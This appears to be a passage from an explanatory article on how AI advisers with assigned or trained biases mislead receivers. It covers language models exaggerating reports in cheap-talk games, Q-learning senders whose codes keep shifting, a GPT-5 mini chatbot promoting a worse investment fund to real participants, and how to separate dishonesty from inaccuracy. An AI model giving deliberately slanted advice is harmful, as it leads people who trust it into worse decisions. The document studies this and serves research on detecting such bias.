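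Hasani Balyani and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the game by asking which action each side would like best. Claude answered correctly 15 times out of 15, GPT-4o 13 times, Gemini 10 times and Llama once. Llama may have repeated the number in its prompt, but excluding Llama barely changes the results. The other models may have named the action they wanted, as many human senders did in Cai and Wang's experiment.

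### What receivers would do with these reports

Suppose a model with a bias of 0.12 always reports ω + 0.12. The table compares two receivers of this report, one who believes it and one who subtracts 0.12, with the receiver in the two-interval equilibrium. It excludes the top of the range, where the model cannot add the full 0.12.

| | Action when ω is 0.4 | Average action | Receiver's average squared error | Adviser's loss |
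|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver believes the report | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Receiver subtracts 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Two-interval equilibrium | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.035 | 0.050 |

The adviser and receiver both do better than in equilibrium, even if the receiver takes every message at face value. An adviser who noticed receivers subtracting 0.12 would add more, but the models got no feedback on their messages, so they could not adjust.

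The analyst would have trouble identifying strategic bias from the actions of either kind of receiver. Those who subtract the offset choose actions spread evenly from 0 to 1, just as they would with a perfectly informed honest adviser. In basic cheap-talk theory, any positive bias produces clumps of actions, so an analyst who relied on it would conclude that this adviser had no bias. Receivers who believe the report choose higher actions on average, but they would do the same with an instrument that reads 0.12 too high.

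The models' reports were less regular than ω + 0.12. After the program corrected for the typical offset, its average squared error was 0.0004 when the models had no bias and 0.0103 when b was 0.12. A constant offset would have left almost no error, so the models must have added different amounts in different cases, though a few messages without a number may also have contributed. An honest adviser whose instrument gave a random reading about 6 percent of the time would leave receivers with the same average error, so the assigned bias also produced error that looks like noise.

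### Noise that the analyst creates

About 98 percent of the messages contained a number. When the program read that number, the average score across the four positive levels of bias was 0.70 or 0.86, depending on how the program used it. The same messages scored 0.24 or 0.30 with programs that relied only on *sentence embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. An embedding doesn't preserve the value of a string such as "0.0592".

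An equilibrium adviser would have scored 0.32 on average. An analyst who used embeddings could therefore have concluded that the models were about as vague as theory predicts, or that they were noisy, when her own program had lost the information. The loss was clear from the messages sent without bias. These were almost perfectly accurate, but the embedding program explained only 53 percent of the variation in ω, while the program that read the numbers explained 99 percent.

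Real receivers could cause the same confusion. If doctors misread the units of a system's suggested doses, their prescriptions would look like those of doctors with an inaccurate adviser.

The original method for counting intervals had a different fault, which was that it penalized steps too heavily. It fitted a staircase to the 200 actions in each condition by minimizing the total squared error plus a penalty of 5.3 per step. Because the actions lie between 0 and 1, their total squared error with a single step is only about 17. For a perfect equilibrium adviser with seven intervals, an exact fit would have scored 7 × 5.3 = 37, so the method would have chosen a poor two-step fit that scored about 15 over the exact one.

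The method could therefore never find more than two intervals, and it found two even when the models reported the truth. Theory also predicts two at a bias of 0.12, so an analyst who looked only at that level would have seen a perfect match, but it would not have been evidence that the models followed the theory. Hasani Balyani and colleagues later corrected the penalty and checked the new method on simulated advisers.

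### Telling the models how many intervals to use

The models' failure to use intervals could mean that they couldn't work them out. To find out, Hasani Balyani and colleagues added four newer models that reason before they answer. They told all eight models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium had, but not where the boundaries were. In a second test they overstated the number by two, which made an equilibrium of that size impossible. The table shows how often the messages named the correct equilibrium interval, as a range across the four levels of bias:

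| Model | Told the right number | Told two too many |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four original models | 0% | 0% |

The newer models could often construct the equilibrium when the prompt gave the right number of intervals. They seldom found it when the number was wrong, so most of them were probably fitting intervals to the given number without checking whether it made sense.

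Following the hint could also make the adviser worse off. With a bias of 0.01, the adviser's loss is 0.0001 if the receiver learns the truth and 0.0034 in the seven-interval equilibrium. The reasoning models' loss was close to 0.0001 before the hint and moved to 0.0034 after it. An adviser can therefore do well without behaving as the theory predicts, as long as receivers learn the truth from its reports and it doesn't try to exploit them further.

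### An adviser trained by its rewards

A model that gets its bias from a prompt shows little about what happens when training rewards an adviser for the receiver's actions. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies that case with Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error.

The algorithm keeps a table with an entry, Q, for every pair of a true number and a message. The entry estimates the payoff from sending that message when that number is true. After each round, the algorithm updates the entry it used:

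new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × payoff

Here α sets how quickly the sender learns. The sender mostly sends messages with high entries, but occasionally sends one at random to test whether it would work better. The receiver knows the current reporting rule, including the random messages, and chooses the average true number given the message.

Suppose first that the two sides want the same action. An algorithm that starts out babbling then learns to send informative messages. If by chance it sends one message slightly more often when ω is 0.2, the receiver's action after that message moves slightly towards 0.2. Sending the message now brings a higher reward when ω is 0.2 and a lower one when ω is far away. The algorithm therefore sends it more often when ω is 0.2 and less often when ω is far away, so the message comes to indicate that ω is near 0.2.

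However, the algorithm may not become fully honest. Because some messages are random, the receiver keeps her actions closer to 0.5, and the algorithm exaggerates to offset this, as does the honest adviser whose messages sometimes go astray. The algorithm then ends up sending the same message for different numbers near 0, and likewise for different numbers near 1.

Calvano and colleagues prove that this does little harm. If the algorithm settles on a rule, that rule reveals the middle number exactly, and neighbouring groups of numbers that share a message differ in size by at most one. With 19 possible numbers, the least informative rule has groups of 4, 3, 2, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A group of n numbers leaves the receiver with an average squared error of (n² − 1)/12, measured in steps between neighbouring numbers. Over all 19 numbers the average is

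2 × (2 × 3 + 3 × 8 + 4 × 15) / (12 × 19) = 0.79

Without advice the error would be 30, so even the worst rule removes 97 percent of it. In simulations with 21 numbers, the advice always removed at least 98 percent of the error, but never all of it.

These groups widen towards both ends of the range, whereas an upward bias makes intervals widen only towards the top. An analyst who misses this difference might mistake the groups for the intervals of a strategically biased adviser.

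### Advice that never settles

Calvano and colleagues prove that when the algorithm's payoff favours higher actions than the receiver's does, the algorithm never settles on any cheap-talk equilibrium, as long as the bias, b, exceeds half the gap between neighbouring numbers. They then simulate what happens instead, with b at 0.1 and 0.2.

In the simulations, the highest numbers shared one or more messages. Below a cut-off, the meanings of the messages kept changing. For each number, the algorithm learned to send the message previously used for a higher number, because it led to a higher action. The message for the lowest number was then sent only at random, so the receiver began to respond to it with an action near 0.5. The algorithm then started using that message for numbers near the middle, and the cycle continued.

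Both sides did better on average than in the best equilibrium, because a receiver who keeps up with the changes learns the lower numbers almost exactly. To do so, she must know the current rule at every moment. Calvano and colleagues suspect that the advice would be less informative if receivers adapted more slowly than the algorithm.

The actions of receivers who keep up with the changing code would look almost as if the adviser were honest, at least below the cut-off. But an analyst who pooled a year of messages would find that each had stood for many different numbers, and she might mistake the changing code for noise. Real recommendation systems are far more complex than a table of entries, so she couldn't assume that they cycle in the same way.

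This algorithm learned to exaggerate from its reward, not from an instruction, so the developer would have to change the reward and retrain it to remove the bias.

### Chatbots told to promote a fund

Neither of these studies had human receivers. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) measured how people respond to a chatbot prompted to promote a particular option.

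Participants in their online experiment decided how much to invest in an index fund in each of six periods, and then chose between two providers of the same fund. Provider A took 2 units from every payment and 9 percent of the final value, while Provider B took 6 units and 3 percent. For a payment of x, the final value is proportional to 0.91(x − 2) with A and 0.97(x − 6) with B. When x is 45, these come to 39.1 with A and 37.8 with B, and when x is 100, they come to 89.2 and 91.2. Every investor had one correct choice, because A is better for payments up to 66 and B for larger ones, however the market performs.

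The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Its prompt contained the investor's payment, both sets of fees, and an instruction to promote a randomly chosen provider. When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model to identify the better provider without this instruction, it was right in 99 percent of 1,000 cases. Its bad advice to investors therefore came almost entirely from the instruction.

In one condition the investors knew only that they were talking to an AI adviser. In another, the chatbot came from their "bank", and they knew that a participant who represented the bank would get a bonus that depended on their choice. They didn't know which choice would earn it. Other investors had human advisers, who earned a commission if the investor chose the provider they were supposed to promote. The share of investors who chose the better provider was:

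| Source of advice | Promotes the better provider | Promotes the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 35% |
| Human without professional experience | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

Without advice, 64 percent of investors chose the better provider. Averaging the two columns gives between 60 and 64 percent for every type of adviser, because the effects of promoting the better provider and promoting the worse one almost cancel. An analyst who knew only how often investors chose well, and not which provider the adviser was promoting, would conclude that the advice had hardly any effect.

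Greubel and colleagues had expected the bank's interest to make investors more sceptical, but the two chatbots' results didn't differ significantly. Investors who don't know which way an adviser is biased can't subtract the bias, but they can give the recommendation less weight. A Bayesian who knew that a random draw had picked the promoted provider would have given the recommendation no weight. The chatbots' arguments about fees could still have deserved some, because investors could check the arithmetic.

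The chatbots changed the share of good choices by 53 to 55 percentage points, depending on which provider they promoted, and the human advisers without professional experience changed it by 31. This difference doesn't show that the chatbots were more biased, because the human advisers also had a reason to promote their provider but may have argued less well or been less willing to mislead. The professionals were closer to the chatbots, though that comparison is based on only 200 investors.

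Most investors chose B without advice, perhaps because they looked for the lower management fee. Of those who should have chosen B, 88 percent did so, but only 28 percent of those who should have chosen A did. Without data on unadvised investors, an analyst might have attributed this preference for B to an adviser. Advice could also lead investors away from the right choice. When a chatbot promoted A to investors for whom B was better, only 48 percent chose B, compared with 88 percent without advice.

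### Poor advice without a motive

Receivers can move just as readily towards bad advice from a system with nothing to gain. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied how 228 US critical care physicians used an AI system's advice on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

For each patient, the system finds the 100 most similar cases in past records, compares the death rates under different treatments and recommends the treatment with the lowest rate. This method can be systematically wrong without favouring any treatment for gain. For example, if doctors had given a drug mainly to the sickest patients, more of the patients who took it would have died, making the drug look harmful.

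On the records of 6,928 other patients, Sivaraman and colleagues estimated that the system's recommendations were better overall than the doctors' decisions. For some kinds of complex case this advantage disappeared. They therefore built the experiment around six complex cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments that five specialists had rated. Some physicians saw a single recommended treatment. Their choices compared with those of unaided physicians as follows:

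| | Unaided | With a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the system's treatment | 8% | 27% |
| Chose a neighbouring treatment, when the advice was good | 49% | 21% |
| Chose a neighbouring treatment, when the advice was poor | 26% | 39% |
| Chose a treatment with the specialists' top rating | 47% | 56% |

Physicians' shift towards the treatment the system recommended did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. If a drug maker had tuned the system to give the same recommendations in the same cases, physicians who did not know about the tuning would presumably have made the same choices. Their shift towards a bad treatment therefore shows that the advice influenced them, but not why the advice was bad.

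The physicians moved selectively towards neighbouring treatments instead of following poor advice blindly. A neighbouring treatment differs from the recommended one by a single step, such as the same fluids with one more drug to raise blood pressure. When the advice was poor, neighbouring treatments were far more often the best choice than ones further away. An analyst who recorded only whether physicians followed the recommendation would count moves to neighbouring treatments as rejections, although the recommendation probably prompted some of them.

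If the physicians had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen a top-rated treatment only 32 percent of the time. They actually managed 56 percent, so their choices made the system look better than it was. (The improvement on the 47 percent that they managed unaided was not statistically significant.)

Other physicians saw a list of treatments to avoid. When the list was poor, they chose the listed treatments only 4 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for unaided physicians. Again, an honest mistake steered physicians away from good treatments, as a deliberate warning might have.

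### Accuracy, honesty and consistency

An analyst who can question the AI system directly can test it as well as study how receivers acted, but only some of the available tests provide evidence about strategic bias.

Hägele and colleagues split error into bias and variance, which measures only how consistent the errors are. This split wouldn't distinguish the sepsis system from a chatbot that promoted the worse fund in every conversation. A model whose exaggeration varied from one answer to the next would show variance as well as bias, even if all its error came from its assigned payoff.

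The score that Hasani Balyani and colleagues use measures how much a receiver could learn from the messages, not whether the messages are true. An adviser who always reported 1 − ω would get a perfect score, because the program would soon learn to reverse the reports. A model that reports 0.52 when the truth is 0.40 may be informative, but it misleads anyone who doesn't know to subtract 0.12.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues contrast their test with TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model's answers repeat common misconceptions. TruthfulQA gives the model no payoff for a false answer. A model that gets a question wrong may have learned the misconception from its training data, so a low score could reflect ignorance as easily as dishonesty. Sycophancy tests instead measure how far a model's answers change to fit what the user already believes.

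A researcher can separate honesty from accuracy only by asking about the same facts with and without a reason to mislead. Greubel and colleagues did this in their check with the two funds. The 99 percent figure measured accuracy, and the recommendations of the worse fund showed the effect of the instruction.

But this method works only if the neutral question removes the reason to mislead. If training had rewarded GPT-5 mini for every customer who chose provider A, it might have named A in answer to the neutral question too, and the researchers could have mistaken a trained bias for an inability to compare fees. They could look for clues by giving it the same arithmetic without mentioning providers. If it solved that correctly but still named A whenever customers were choosing a fund, poor arithmetic would be an unlikely explanation for its errors.
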